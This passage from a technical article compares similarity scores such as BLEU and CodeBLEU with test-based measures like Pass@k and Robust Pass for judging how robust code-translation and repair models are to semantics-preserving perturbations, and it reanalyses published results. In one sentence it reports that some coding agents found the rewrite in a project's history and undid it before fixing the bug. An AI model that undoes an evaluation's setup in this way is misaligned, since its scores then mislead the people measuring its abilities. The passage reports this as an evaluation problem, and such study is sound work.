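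Claude and Gemini are even more closely matched, with the same clean score of 28.92. Gemini, the reasoning model, scored higher under BFS (13.28 against 8.85), slightly higher under DFS (12.97 against 12.11) and higher under the subtree attack (17.25 against 15.44). Claude scored higher on renamed functions. Between Qwen3 and Llama 4, the reasoning model was also ahead on all three damaging attacks and marginally behind on renaming. The clean scores can't explain these differences, but two pairs aren't enough to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the companies' models.

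Intermediate steps would plausibly help with code written backwards, because a model can first put the tokens in order and then translate. But Wu and colleagues found that prompting strategy made little difference, even though their chain-of-thought prompt also asked for intermediate steps. If reasoning is the cause, the benefit apparently comes from training that a one-line instruction does not replace.

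The other half of their study used the CoTR benchmark, which contains translations between Java and Python and perturbations that preserve behaviour. These exchange one kind of loop for another, replace expressions, permute parts of the code or exchange conditions. The programs have tests, so Wu and colleagues could measure Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's translation passes. They report its relative drop as

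RD@1 = 1 − RP@1 / Pass@1

where RP@1 is the corresponding pass rate on perturbed code. They sampled 200 test items here as well and averaged the results over the five prompts.

| Model | Reasoning model | Java to Python | Stated drop | Python to Java | Stated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.891 → 0.839 | 0.058 | 0.798 → 0.752 | 0.058 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 0.862 → 0.796 | 0.078 | 0.803 → 0.748 | 0.069 |
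| Llama 4 Scout | No | 0.824 → 0.760 | 0.078 | 0.746 → 0.697 | 0.066 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.889 → 0.784 | 0.118 | 0.821 → 0.740 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.852 → 0.739 | 0.133 | 0.795 → 0.716 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3 | Yes | 0.880 → 0.765 | 0.131 | 0.558 → 0.384 | 0.383 |

Language models again had smaller drops than the fine-tuned models, whose results Wu and colleagues took from the original CoTR paper. The order among the language models was the reverse of that under DFS, with every reasoning model losing more than every non-reasoning one in both translation directions. GPT-4o, the least robust of the six under DFS, was the most robust here.

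The difference is modest. From Java to Python, the reasoning models lost about 11 percentage points on average and the others about 6, a gap of about ten functions in 200. With three models in each group, chance alone would separate the groups this completely once in 20 times for a given attack and direction. The opposite separation under BFS and DFS is just as likely to occur by chance, so neither pattern is conclusive about reasoning models as a class.

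Wu and colleagues suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the kind of perturbation and the dataset. That may be right, but the metric and one of the two languages also changed. The structural attacks were scored by similarity to a C# or Java reference, and the CoTR perturbations by running the translated code. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could have reversed the order.

The CoTR outputs could easily be scored with BLEU as well as tests, provided the benchmark's parallel programs serve as references. If reasoning models still lost more, the metric would be an unlikely cause. Scoring the structural attacks with tests would be harder, because the CodeXGLUE pairs have none. An experimenter would have to apply the BFS, DFS, subtree and signature attacks to the CoTR programs and run the translations.

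### Qwen3's two different drops

The table lists a drop of 0.383 for Qwen3 from Python to Java, but the two pass rates beside it give 1 − 0.384/0.558, or 0.312. The other 11 stated drops match their pass rates to within about 0.001.

The likely explanation is that the stated figure is the average of five separate relative drops, one for each prompt. Qwen3 did poorly on this task without worked examples and better with them. As an invented example, suppose its pass rate fell from 0.40 to 0.20 on each of three prompts, and from 0.80 to 0.66 on each of the two with worked examples. The average pass rate would fall from 0.56 to 0.384, a relative drop of 0.314, while the average of the five relative drops would be 0.37. Both results are close to the published figures. For the other models, the prompts apparently made so little difference that the order of averaging hardly mattered.

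Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen3's weak results to the test framework. Their prompt asked for a static Java function without an enclosing class, and Qwen3 often failed to produce one, a problem they did not see in the other models. Its translations may therefore have failed even when it understood the Python code. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) examines such false failures in code translation by language models, checking compiler flags, library links and converted tests without changing the translated code.

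However, formatting failures could explain Qwen3's result only if the perturbations made the model break the required format more often. If 30% of outputs failed for this reason on clean and perturbed code alike, both pass rates would shrink by the same factor and the relative drop would stay the same. More frequent formatting failures on perturbed code would be a real lack of robustness, but in following instructions rather than translating code.

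### Newer models

All six language models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The exact drops are now mainly of historical interest, and even the ranking of the companies' models may no longer hold. The measurement problems do not depend on the models, because a newer model scored against the same references would still lose BLEU points for its style.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the Java and C# experiment with newer models. Fan and colleagues included a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but their comparison uses clean code. The nearest related work, *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), is a case study of perturbations in a system that translates C to Rust, so it cannot confirm or refute the results for Java and C#.

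## Do similarity scores track correct code?

To interpret a drop in a similarity score, an evaluator needs to know how closely the score follows correctness. Researchers have studied this at two levels. Some average each system's scores over a test set and compare the averages with human ratings or pass rates. A score has system-level validity if better systems have higher averages. Others look at the scores of individual programs. A score has program-level validity if correct programs usually score higher than incorrect ones.

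Both kinds of study often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if two measures rise together perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### Human ratings of whole systems

The original evidence for CodeBLEU is at the system level. Ren and colleagues compared four systems that write Java methods from English descriptions, four that translate Java to C#, and three that repair Java code. Ten programmers rated the outputs for 50 inputs per task on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings had these correlations with the average scores:

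| Score | Code from descriptions | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

Each of these high correlations is based on only three or four averages. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.950 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with three it must exceed 0.997. For repair, only the correlation for exact match is significant. All three scores rank the systems in the same order as the programmers did on every task, so the correlations differ only because the gaps between systems differ in size. One of the four translation "systems" was a group of human experts, whose translations scored 84.75 on CodeBLEU.

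The evidence for CodeBLEU's recommended weights is even weaker. Giving more weight to the syntax tree and data flow raised the correlations from 0.977 to 0.981, from 0.970 to 0.975, and from 0.979 to 0.980, on the same few systems.

The repair results also show that a high score can be misleading. The three systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93, but their average human ratings were only 1.4 to 2.0 out of 5. A bug fix usually changes a small part of a function, so output that copies most of the input resembles the reference. Across the same systems, exact match rose from 3% to 17.6%, while BLEU rose by less than three points. Ren and colleagues suggest that exact match tracked the human ratings so well because a bug usually has one expected fix, and the programmers judged the outputs against it.

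### Human ratings of single translations

Tran and colleagues compared scores and ratings for individual methods. They sampled 375 Java-to-C# translations from each model, and a developer with more than eight years of experience in both languages rated them from 0 to 4. A 4 meant that the translation did the same thing as the reference. Lower ratings depended on whether the developer was willing to fix and reuse the code.

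The models included lpSMT; mppSMT, which translates one syntactic unit at a time; and GNMT, Google's neural translation system. The table shows how well several scores correlate with the ratings. RUBY chooses between string, tree and graph similarity.

| Model | BLEU | String | Tree | Graph | RUBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lpSMT | 0.570 | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| mppSMT | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.820 | 0.910 | 0.815 |
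| GNMT | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.927 | 0.764 |

On average, BLEU's correlation was 0.583 and RUBY's was 0.775. Graph similarity correlated best, but only 75 of the 375 outputs from lpSMT, 128 from GNMT and 239 from mppSMT were well formed enough for it to be calculated. String similarity, which RUBY uses only when its other measures are unavailable, did about as well as BLEU.

The ratings came from one person, and random errors in them would lower every correlation in the table. BLEU's true program-level correlation may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.583. Even so, ratings for lpSMT translations with a BLEU score of 0.75 varied widely, from 1 to 4. One mppSMT translation had full marks but a BLEU score of only 0.4, because it used a `for` loop where the reference used a `foreach` loop and because its spacing differed.

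Tran and colleagues then built a scrambled version of mppSMT by rearranging phrases in its translations in ways that left the BLEU scores unchanged. The average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62, or about one step on the original scale. RUBY fell by a similar amount. If an attack had caused this scrambling, an evaluator using BLEU would have reported no drop. However, Tran and colleagues designed the errors to exploit a weakness in BLEU, and a real model is unlikely to make exactly these errors.

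### How large a difference has to be

Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues asked how far apart two systems' scores must be before the difference can be trusted. They used two Python datasets: CoNaLa, which consists mostly of one-line answers to programming questions, and a set of classes that describe cards in the game Hearthstone. Programmers rated how helpful each output was, with about four ratings per output. These are the averages for five models on CoNaLa, with the ratings rescaled to 0–100:

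| Model | Human rating | BLEU | CodeBLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.74 | 12.37 | 30.97 | 17.51 |
| TranX | 26.69 | 28.58 | 33.02 | 28.30 |
| TranX, pre-trained | 35.22 | 31.48 | 34.07 | 31.14 |
| TranX, pre-trained and reranked | 40.10 | 33.14 | 34.33 | 32.67 |
| Codex | 59.85 | 33.04 | 46.58 | 42.84 |

The correlation with the ratings, calculated from these averages, is 0.85 for BLEU, 0.89 for CodeBLEU and above 0.99 for chrF. Codex and the best TranX model have about the same BLEU score, although programmers rated Codex 20 points higher. Codex was the only one of the five models not trained on this dataset, so it had less opportunity to learn the style of the references. The large language models in the Java and C# experiment had the same disadvantage against the fine-tuned ones.

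Codex had the highest CodeBLEU score, but the other four models scored almost the same as each other. The best TranX model scored 31 points higher than the baseline in human ratings but only 3 points higher in CodeBLEU.

Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created more models from the original five. They replaced between 1% and 30% of a model's outputs, swapping either its worst-rated answers for the best available ones or its best-rated answers for the worst available ones. For each pair of models, they tested whether the metric scores differed significantly and whether the ratings did.

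"Out of the BLEU" concludes that a difference of less than two points on a 100-point scale is not enough to call one model better, and it recommends at least five points on CoNaLa. For BLEU, even these thresholds look too low. On CoNaLa, BLEU disagreed with the programmers who graded the code on 12% of the model pairs whose scores differed significantly by five to ten points. On Hearthstone, it disagreed with them on 27% of the pairs with a significant difference of four points or more.

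CodeBLEU had the opposite problem on the Hearthstone data. It showed no significant difference for 356 of the 435 pairs of models, but human ratings differed significantly in 75% of those cases. All of these models were altered versions of two originals, so the experiment resembles a robustness test in which part of a system's output gets better or worse, and CodeBLEU usually missed the change. The 75% may be somewhat inflated because the experimenters used the same human ratings to choose which outputs to replace and to judge the result.

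RUBY performed less well here than it had earlier. Its results differed from the programmers' judgments on 19% of all CoNaLa pairs and 34% of the Hearthstone pairs, compared with 8% and 28% for chrF. CoNaLa's one-line programs have little structure for RUBY to compare, which may partly explain its result on that dataset.

### Comparisons with test results

The strongest program-level evidence for CodeBLEU comes from a study of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) removed the bodies of 892 Java methods from open-source projects, asked Copilot to rewrite each one from a one-sentence description and the surrounding file, and ran the projects' own tests. About 13% of the methods passed. The median CodeBLEU score was about 0.80 for passing methods and about 0.40 for failing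 ones.

The scores of passing and failing methods still overlapped. A quarter of the passing methods scored below 0.50, and a quarter of the failing ones scored above roughly 0.60. One passing method scored 0.45 because Copilot left out a redundant check before removing an item from a list. Another passing method was 165 token edits away from the original, but its low similarity was a useful warning because it also moved three-dimensional points, which the original did not, and the tests did not detect the difference.

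In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker relationship in decompilation, the translation of low-level code back into a higher-level form. They generated 1,024 random C programs and compiled each one without optimisation (O0) and with heavy optimisation (O3). A language model from Meta translated the resulting assembly code into LLVM code, an intermediate language used by compilers. They then compiled and ran the translations. A translation passed if its checksum, a number calculated from the program's intermediate values, matched the original's.

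They measured similarity between the original assembly code and the recompiled version:

| Setting | Passed / failed | BLEU, single tokens | BLEU, up to four tokens | CodeBLEU | Mean CodeBLEU, passed / failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 338 / 228 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| O3 | 643 / 276 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.75 |

The middle three columns show correlations with passing. CodeBLEU had the strongest correlation of the three scores at O3 and almost none at O0. If scores in each group were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 would mean a random passing program outscored a random failing one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

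These correlations leave out the translations that did not compile, 458 at O0 and 105 at O3, because they could not be turned back into assembly code. A similarity score might have caught those failures. The paper also does not explain how CodeBLEU's tree and data-flow comparisons were adapted to assembly code, so the results are better evidence about decompilation than about translation between Java and C#.

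*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on 115 Java problems that require several threads to run at once. A program passed if it compiled and a model checker, a tool that systematically explores the orders in which threads can run, found no error. The paper measured similarity with only the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU. Correct programs had a median score of 0.536, and many incorrect ones scored higher.

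Huang and colleagues cite Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B as models with moderate CodeBLEU scores (0.50 and 0.47) despite very low pass rates. This fits Mistral, which passed 2.6% of the problems, better than Mixtral, which passed 28.7%. Zephyr 7B is a clearer mismatch, since it passed only 3.5% but scored 0.53, while Llama 3.3 passed 49.6% and scored 0.51. Nearly all of Zephyr's failures were compilation errors, and CodeBLEU can give partial credit for the structure of code that does not compile.

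Across all 23 models, however, the correlation between average CodeBLEU and pass rate is about 0.72, calculated from the published results. CodeBLEU is therefore somewhat useful for comparing models here, even though it is poor at distinguishing correct individual programs from incorrect ones. Pass rate is also an imperfect measure of correctness. The experimenters inspected 115 passing programs by hand and found nine that did not do what the problem asked.

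Two of the methods that Fan and colleagues tested had close overall CodeBLEU scores but differed greatly in correctness. StructCoder, a small trained model, passed the tests on 20.5% of translations from Java to C# and 18% in the other direction. UniTrans, which uses a large language model and repairs its translations using tests, passed on 96.1% and 99.8%. StructCoder is also trained to predict syntax-tree paths and data flow, which may help it produce the kinds of structure that CodeBLEU rewards.

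Fan and colleagues also compared passing and failing outputs within each method. Passing outputs scored 16 to 28 points higher on average for the smaller trained models, but only 10 to 13 points higher for large language models and most methods built on them.

### Why the findings differ

Averaging explains much of the difference between system-level and program-level results. Suppose correct programs score 10 points higher than incorrect ones on average, but scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the programs are correct, the correlation between score and correctness is only 0.24. If an evaluator instead averages the scores of 500 programs for each of many systems, whose pass rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, most of the random variation cancels out. The correlation between average score and pass rate is then 0.94, even though the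 metric is the same.

Averaging does not remove a difference that affects all of a system's outputs. If one model consistently writes in the style of the references and another does not, a larger test set only gives a more precise measurement of that difference. This likely explains why BLEU undervalued Codex and why StructCoder scored so close to UniTrans.

The correlation also depends on how widely the systems differ in quality. Ren and colleagues compared translation systems whose exact-match scores ranged from 13% to 64%, and almost any sensible score would rank such different systems correctly. In the CONCUR results, the correlation of 0.72 depends on including both very strong and very weak models. Among the 11 models that passed between 20% and 50% of the problems, it is only about 0.38.

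Similarity scores are also more informative when a problem has few good answers. Copilot could use the rest of the file and may have seen the original methods during training, so a correct answer was often close to the original. Problems about threads allow many different designs, and even correct programs in CONCUR usually scored little more than 0.5. Repair is hard to score because the buggy input is already close to the reference. Copying the bug gets a high BLEU score, while exact match counts only the expected fix as correct.

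Some researchers now avoid similarity scores altogether when evaluating code translation. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) judged 67,071 translations by running them, arguing that similarity scores correlate poorly with correctness. Their claim fits the results for single programs reasonably well, but it is too broad for comparisons between systems of very different quality.

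### From ranking systems to measuring a drop

A robustness test compares a system's clean and attacked scores, which has the advantage that a constant difference in style affects both alike. But the comparison lacks the wide range of quality that makes system-level correlations high. A metric's usefulness here depends on how much its average score changes when some correct outputs become incorrect.

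If a share p of the outputs is correct, the average score is

S = p × S_pass + (1 − p) × S_fail

where S_pass and S_fail are the average scores of correct and incorrect outputs. If an attack changes p but leaves those two averages alone, then

change in S = (S_pass − S_fail) × change in p

The drop therefore depends on the score gap between passing and failing outputs. The table applies this formula to a 20-percentage-point fall in the pass rate, using the CodeBLEU gaps from the studies above. The Copilot figure is approximate because it is based on medians.

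| Source of the gap | Gap in CodeBLEU points | Expected change in CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Mastropaolo and colleagues, Copilot | about 40 | −8 |
| Fan and colleagues, smaller trained models | 16 to 28 | −3.2 to −5.7 |
| Fan and colleagues, large language models | 10 to 13 | −1.9 to −2.7 |
| Näumann and colleagues, O3 | 5 | −1 |
| Näumann and colleagues, O0 | −1 | +0.2 |

If a fifth of a large language model's outputs went from correct to incorrect, CodeBLEU might fall by only about two points, roughly the size of difference that Evtikhiev and colleagues consider too small to trust. A fall in the pass rate from 90% to 70% would be a relative drop of 22%, while a fall in CodeBLEU from 75 to 73 would be a relative drop of less than 3%. The same loss of correct code could lower CodeBLEU two or three times as much in a smaller trained model, because its failures resemble the references less.

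Real attacks can also change the two averages. A change in style alone, as with the renamed method, lowers S_pass. If scrambled input makes a model return fragments or nothing, S_fail falls sharply and the score drops much further than the formula predicts. Similarity scores are therefore more reliable for detecting severe damage than for detecting plausible code with a small mistake.

Averages can hide changes even when the evaluator runs tests. Mastropaolo and colleagues reworded each of their 892 descriptions by hand without changing its meaning, and Copilot produced different code for 46% of the methods. The number of methods that passed rose slightly, from 112 to 122, but only 98 passed both times, because Copilot lost 14 correct answers and gained 24 others. The totals alone suggest a robust system, and the experimenters could see these losses and gains only by comparing the results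 method by method.

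## Robustness measured by running the code

A program that behaves correctly passes its tests whatever names or loops it uses, so pass rates avoid many of the problems of comparing code with a reference solution. The measures below still differ in how they count changes in individual answers. In the previous section, for example, Copilot's pass rate stayed steady although it lost 14 correct answers and gained 24.

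### Pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, whose problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. To estimate Pass@k, they generated n programs per problem and counted the c programs that passed every test:

Pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If three of ten programs pass, Pass@1 is 30% and Pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 83.2%, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that it is biased.

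Pass@k can hide the damage from an attack when k is large. Suppose a model generates ten programs for a problem, and an attack reduces the number that pass from eight to two. Pass@1 falls from 80% to 20%, but Pass@10 stays at 100% because at least one program still passes.

### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, rewrote the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Their roughly 30 transformations change the docstring (the English description inside a function), the function's name, the syntax of partly written code or its layout. Because many of these involve random choices, they made s versions of each prompt, usually five. With one generated program per prompt, their three measures are:

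- Robust Pass = problems solved in all s versions / all problems
- Robust Drop = (Pass@1 − Robust Pass) / Pass@1
- Robust Relative = (losses + gains) / all problems

A loss is a problem that the model solves in its original form but fails in at least one version. A gain is a problem that it fails originally but solves in at least one version. Here are three invented models on ten problems, assuming that every problem solved in all versions was also solved originally:

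| Model | Solved originally | Solved in all versions | Losses | Gains | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 50% | 40% |

A, B and C tie on Robust Pass. C has the largest Robust Drop only because it solved more problems to begin with. A and B also tie on Robust Drop, but B's results changed on five problems and A's on two. That may not make B worse, since it solved three problems that A never solved. Wang and colleagues count gains as a lack of robustness but concede that this is arguable.

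Their results include a tie of this kind. The CodeGen-multi models with 6 and 16 billion parameters each solved 32 of the 164 HumanEval problems originally and 19 under every change to the function name. Robust Relative was 12.2% (20 problems) for the smaller model and 9.1% (15 problems) for the larger. If the 19 problems were all among the original 32, both models lost 13, while the smaller gained seven and the larger two. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) ranks models by Robust Pass, then Robust Drop, then Robust Relative, which would favour the larger model here.

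Robust Pass and Robust Drop can rank models differently. Under syntax changes to HumanEval, GPT-J had the lowest Robust Drop of the nine models, at 68%, but it solved every version of only 7.9% of problems. CodeGen-16B-mono had a Robust Drop of 71% and solved every version of 15.9% of problems.

The 2025 paper also gives Robust Drop a range from 0 to 1. But *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the formula allows negative values, because a model can solve more problems in all their altered versions than in their original form.

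### Worst cases and random variation

A worst-case measure depends on how many chances a model has to fail. In ReCode's results by category, a problem counts as solved only if the model solves every version under every transformation in the category. ReCode has ten transformations for docstrings and six for function names, which may partly explain why the average Robust Drop on HumanEval was higher for docstrings (61%) than for function names (42%).

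Each altered prompt must also describe the same program as the original. Wang and colleagues had five people judge a sample of altered prompts, and for 90% of the prompts, a majority considered the meaning exactly preserved. If one altered prompt in ten did change the task, and such errors were independent, 41% of problems with five altered prompts each would have at least one faulty prompt.

Randomness in the model's output also inflates the drop. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, regardless of how the problem is rewritten. It would still solve all five versions only 59% of the time, which is a Robust Drop of 34%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having the model always choose its most likely next token.

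*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead compares averages over repeated runs. The researchers tested agents, language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, on 54 bug reports and feature requests from real projects. Each agent ran 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. In the combination with the largest drop, three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that drop.

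Those agents also spent up to 23% more on tokens after the rewrite, sometimes with almost no change in success, and a pass rate does not include that cost. Some agents noticed the rewrite in the project's history and undid it before fixing the bug, so their success on those runs may not show that they can work with altered code.

### Requiring every answer to be right

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) applies an all-variants rule to a different task, in which the model reads a short Python program and predicts its output for a given input. Spiess and colleagues gave each of 684 programs ten new inputs and ran the programs to find the correct outputs. Under their measure, Program-level Strict Robustness, a program counts as correct only if the model predicts all ten outputs correctly. The measure resembles Robust Pass with ten versions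 instead of five, except that the correct answer can change with the input.

| Model | Original input | Average over new inputs | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.2% | 43.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 34.9% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Nemotron has a higher average than Qwen2.5 Math but gets every answer right for fewer programs, so its correct answers are less concentrated in particular programs. GPT-5.2's errors are concentrated in a subset of programs. It gets all ten inputs right for 56% of programs, but would do so for only about 10% if it had an independent 79.6% chance of being right on each input.

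The average drop for GPT-5.2 also depended heavily on the prompt. When Spiess and colleagues tried a longer prompt that told models to track data types and report errors, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The drop between them therefore shrank from 19.5 points to 0.2. The 99% accuracy may have depended on the familiar benchmark appearing in its usual form, but the experiment does not establish this.

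### The original CoTR study

The CoTR experiment applies worst-case scoring to code translation. In *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ten models on pairs of Java and Python functions and tested them on 200 more. They used the four kinds of semantics-preserving rewrite listed in section 5. One turns `a += b` into `a = a + b`, and another negates an `if` condition and swaps its two branches.

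The attack tries combinations of these rewrites until one makes the translation fail a test. If a model already fails on the original function, the attack leaves the function alone and counts it as a failure, so Robust Pass can never exceed Pass@1.

Yang and colleagues used seven measures: BLEU, CodeBLEU, exact match, the share of translations that run without an error, Pass@1, Robust Pass and Robust Drop. The attack lowered every model's pass rate, by 14% to 47%. For example, CodeT5's pass rate on Java-to-Python translation fell from 76% to 60%.

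The study reports BLEU, CodeBLEU and exact match only for unaltered inputs, so it cannot show whether these scores and the tests would have measured similar damage from the alterations. Even on unaltered inputs, the scores sometimes ranked models differently from the tests. In Java-to-Python translation, NatGen scored about one point higher than CodeT5 on both BLEU and CodeBLEU, but CodeT5's translations passed the tests for 76% of functions and NatGen's for 73.5%. That difference of five functions is too small to prove which model was better.

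After PLBART was trained on rewritten examples as well as the originals to make it more robust, its Robust Drop on Java-to-Python translation fell from 33% to 3%. Most of that improvement came from a fall in clean Pass@1 from 70% to 51.5%, while Robust Pass rose only from 47% to 50%. Robust Drop alone therefore greatly overstates how much the defence helped.

### HEJ-Robust: tests and CodeBLEU on the same repairs

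Unlike the CoTR study, *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) reports both a pass rate and CodeBLEU before and after each perturbation. Rabbi and Yang started from a Java version of HumanEval in which people had inserted a bug into each of 164 programs. They applied eight semantics-preserving transformations to produce 1,450 altered programs. Some programs appear several times, especially in the set with reordered conditions.

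The renaming transformations use language models to suggest natural names and change only one name per program. Rabbi and Yang located the buggy lines again by hand and discarded cases where a transformation had changed the buggy line. They then tested two sizes of PLBART and three of CodeT5, all fine-tuned for repair. Each model generated ten candidate fixes per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any candidate passed all the tests.

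The table gives the range across the five models for each transformation:

| Transformation | Altered programs | Relative change in Pass@10 | Change in CodeBLEU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 100 | −57.3% to −50.5% | −0.74 to +0.18 |
| Rename the method | 149 | −8.0% to −3.1% | −0.35 to −0.04 |
| Rename a parameter | 162 | −5.9% to +4.7% | −0.25 to +0.21 |
| Invert a Boolean variable and its uses | 7 | −43.7% to +77.8% | −0.59 to −0.23 |
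| Exchange `for` and `while` loops | 142 | −16.8% to −4.8% | +0.10 to +1.07 |
| Reorder conditions | 603 | −13.7% to −7.1% | +1.81 to +2.48 |
| Insert a log statement | 173 | −9.7% to +1.6% | −0.25 to +0.30 |
| Insert error handling (`try`/`catch`) | 114 | −42.9% to −10.4% | −0.23 to +0.36 |

Renaming one local variable cut Pass@10 by more than half for every model, while CodeBLEU moved by less than a point. When `a == b` became `b == a`, all five models fixed fewer bugs, but their CodeBLEU scores rose by about two points. An evaluator using only CodeBLEU would have concluded that renaming the variable had almost no effect and that swapping the operands improved performance. The seven Boolean programs are too few to support any conclusion.

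The published pass rates appear to contain a calculation error. With 100 bugs and exactly ten candidates for each, Pass@10 must be a whole percentage, but PLBART-base's rates are 14.53% before the variable is renamed and 6.54% after. These equal 17/117 and 7/107, and all ten rates for this transformation fit the same formula, the number of bugs fixed divided by 100 plus that number. If the rates should have been divided by 100 alone, PLBART-base's real rates are 17% and 7%, and the five models' drops range from 58% to 63%. The published drops would then be too small, and the contrast with CodeBLEU would be even greater.

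CodeBLEU probably falls so little when a model fixes fewer bugs because buggy and repaired code are nearly identical, as in the repair task of Ren and colleagues. In the running example, writing `<` instead of `>` lowers equal-weight CodeBLEU by 4.25 points. If ten more bugs in every 100 went unfixed and each lowered the score for its example by that much, the average would fall by only about 0.4 points. PLBART-base fixed ten fewer bugs by the corrected count, and its CodeBLEU fell by 0.2.

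This is only a partial explanation, because the models' CodeBLEU scores were about 81 to 86, lower than one would expect if outputs differed from the reference by only a token. Rabbi and Yang do not describe how they combined the scores of the ten candidates, or whether they applied each transformation to the reference too. Either choice could have contributed to the two-point rise.

The large effect of renaming a local variable is also puzzling, since the same method of choosing names had little effect on parameters. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on familiar patterns of names. An experimenter could apply the same renaming to the human-written fixes and check that they still pass the tests, to rule out a fault in the transformation.

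Rabbi and Yang recommend Pass@k for future work on the robustness of program repair, and their results support this. They are weaker evidence about translation, where the model has to write the whole function in another language and a failed output can differ much more from the reference.

### Tests that accept or reject the wrong programs

Passing a test suite does not prove that a program is correct. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), and the agent in first place dropped to fifth.

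Weak tests make a measured drop smaller, as a metric's floor does. If the tests accept 10% of incorrect programs and an attack cuts the true pass rate from 80% to 40%, the measured rate falls from 82% to 46%, a relative drop of 44% instead of 50%.

Tests can also be too strict. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that a similar review of SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, found tasks that were too strict, vague or misleading.

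If tests reject the same share of correct programs before and after an attack, the measured absolute drop is smaller than the true one, but the relative drop is unaffected. A bigger problem is that a perturbation could lead the model to a different correct solution that the tests reject. This would look like a loss of robustness, as a harmless change of style does under BLEU.

### Output format and missing tests

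A model can also fail because its answer has the wrong form, as Qwen3 did when it left out the required static Java function. Spiess and colleagues found the same problem when they chose inputs that made programs stop with an error. The standard prompt asked for an output value and did not mention errors, and GPT-5.2 identified the right error in 14.8% of cases. This rose to 80.6% after they added an instruction and an example showing how to report an error. The low first score therefore reflected how the model interpreted the prompt more than its ability to follow the program.

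Adding tests to a dataset that has none, such as the Java and C# pairs, takes work. Yang and colleagues employed ten postgraduate students to write five tests for each of their 200 test functions. Each student could write at most 50 tests per half-day, so the writing alone, without any checking, would take all ten at least a full day. Generated code may also be unsafe to run, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues built an isolated environment for it.

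### When the correct behaviour is unclear

Running tests avoids the need for a new reference under some perturbations. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a half-written function whose loop variable changes from `i` to `b`. The model has to use `b` in the rest of the function, so the old reference, which uses `i`, would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues join the model's code to the altered prompt and run the whole function, so they don't have to match the old text. If the function is renamed, the tests must call it by its new name.

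Robustness to deletion and scrambling is harder to measure by running the code. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews experiments that make controlled changes to code. Most of the studies it covers use semantics-preserving changes, and it places other changes outside the usual scope of metamorphic testing.

An experimenter could still run the original tests after the subtree attack deletes a line of code. Those tests check for the original code's behaviour, so a faithful translation of the damaged code would fail them, just as it loses points when compared with a fixed reference text.

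### Near misses and what similarity scores add

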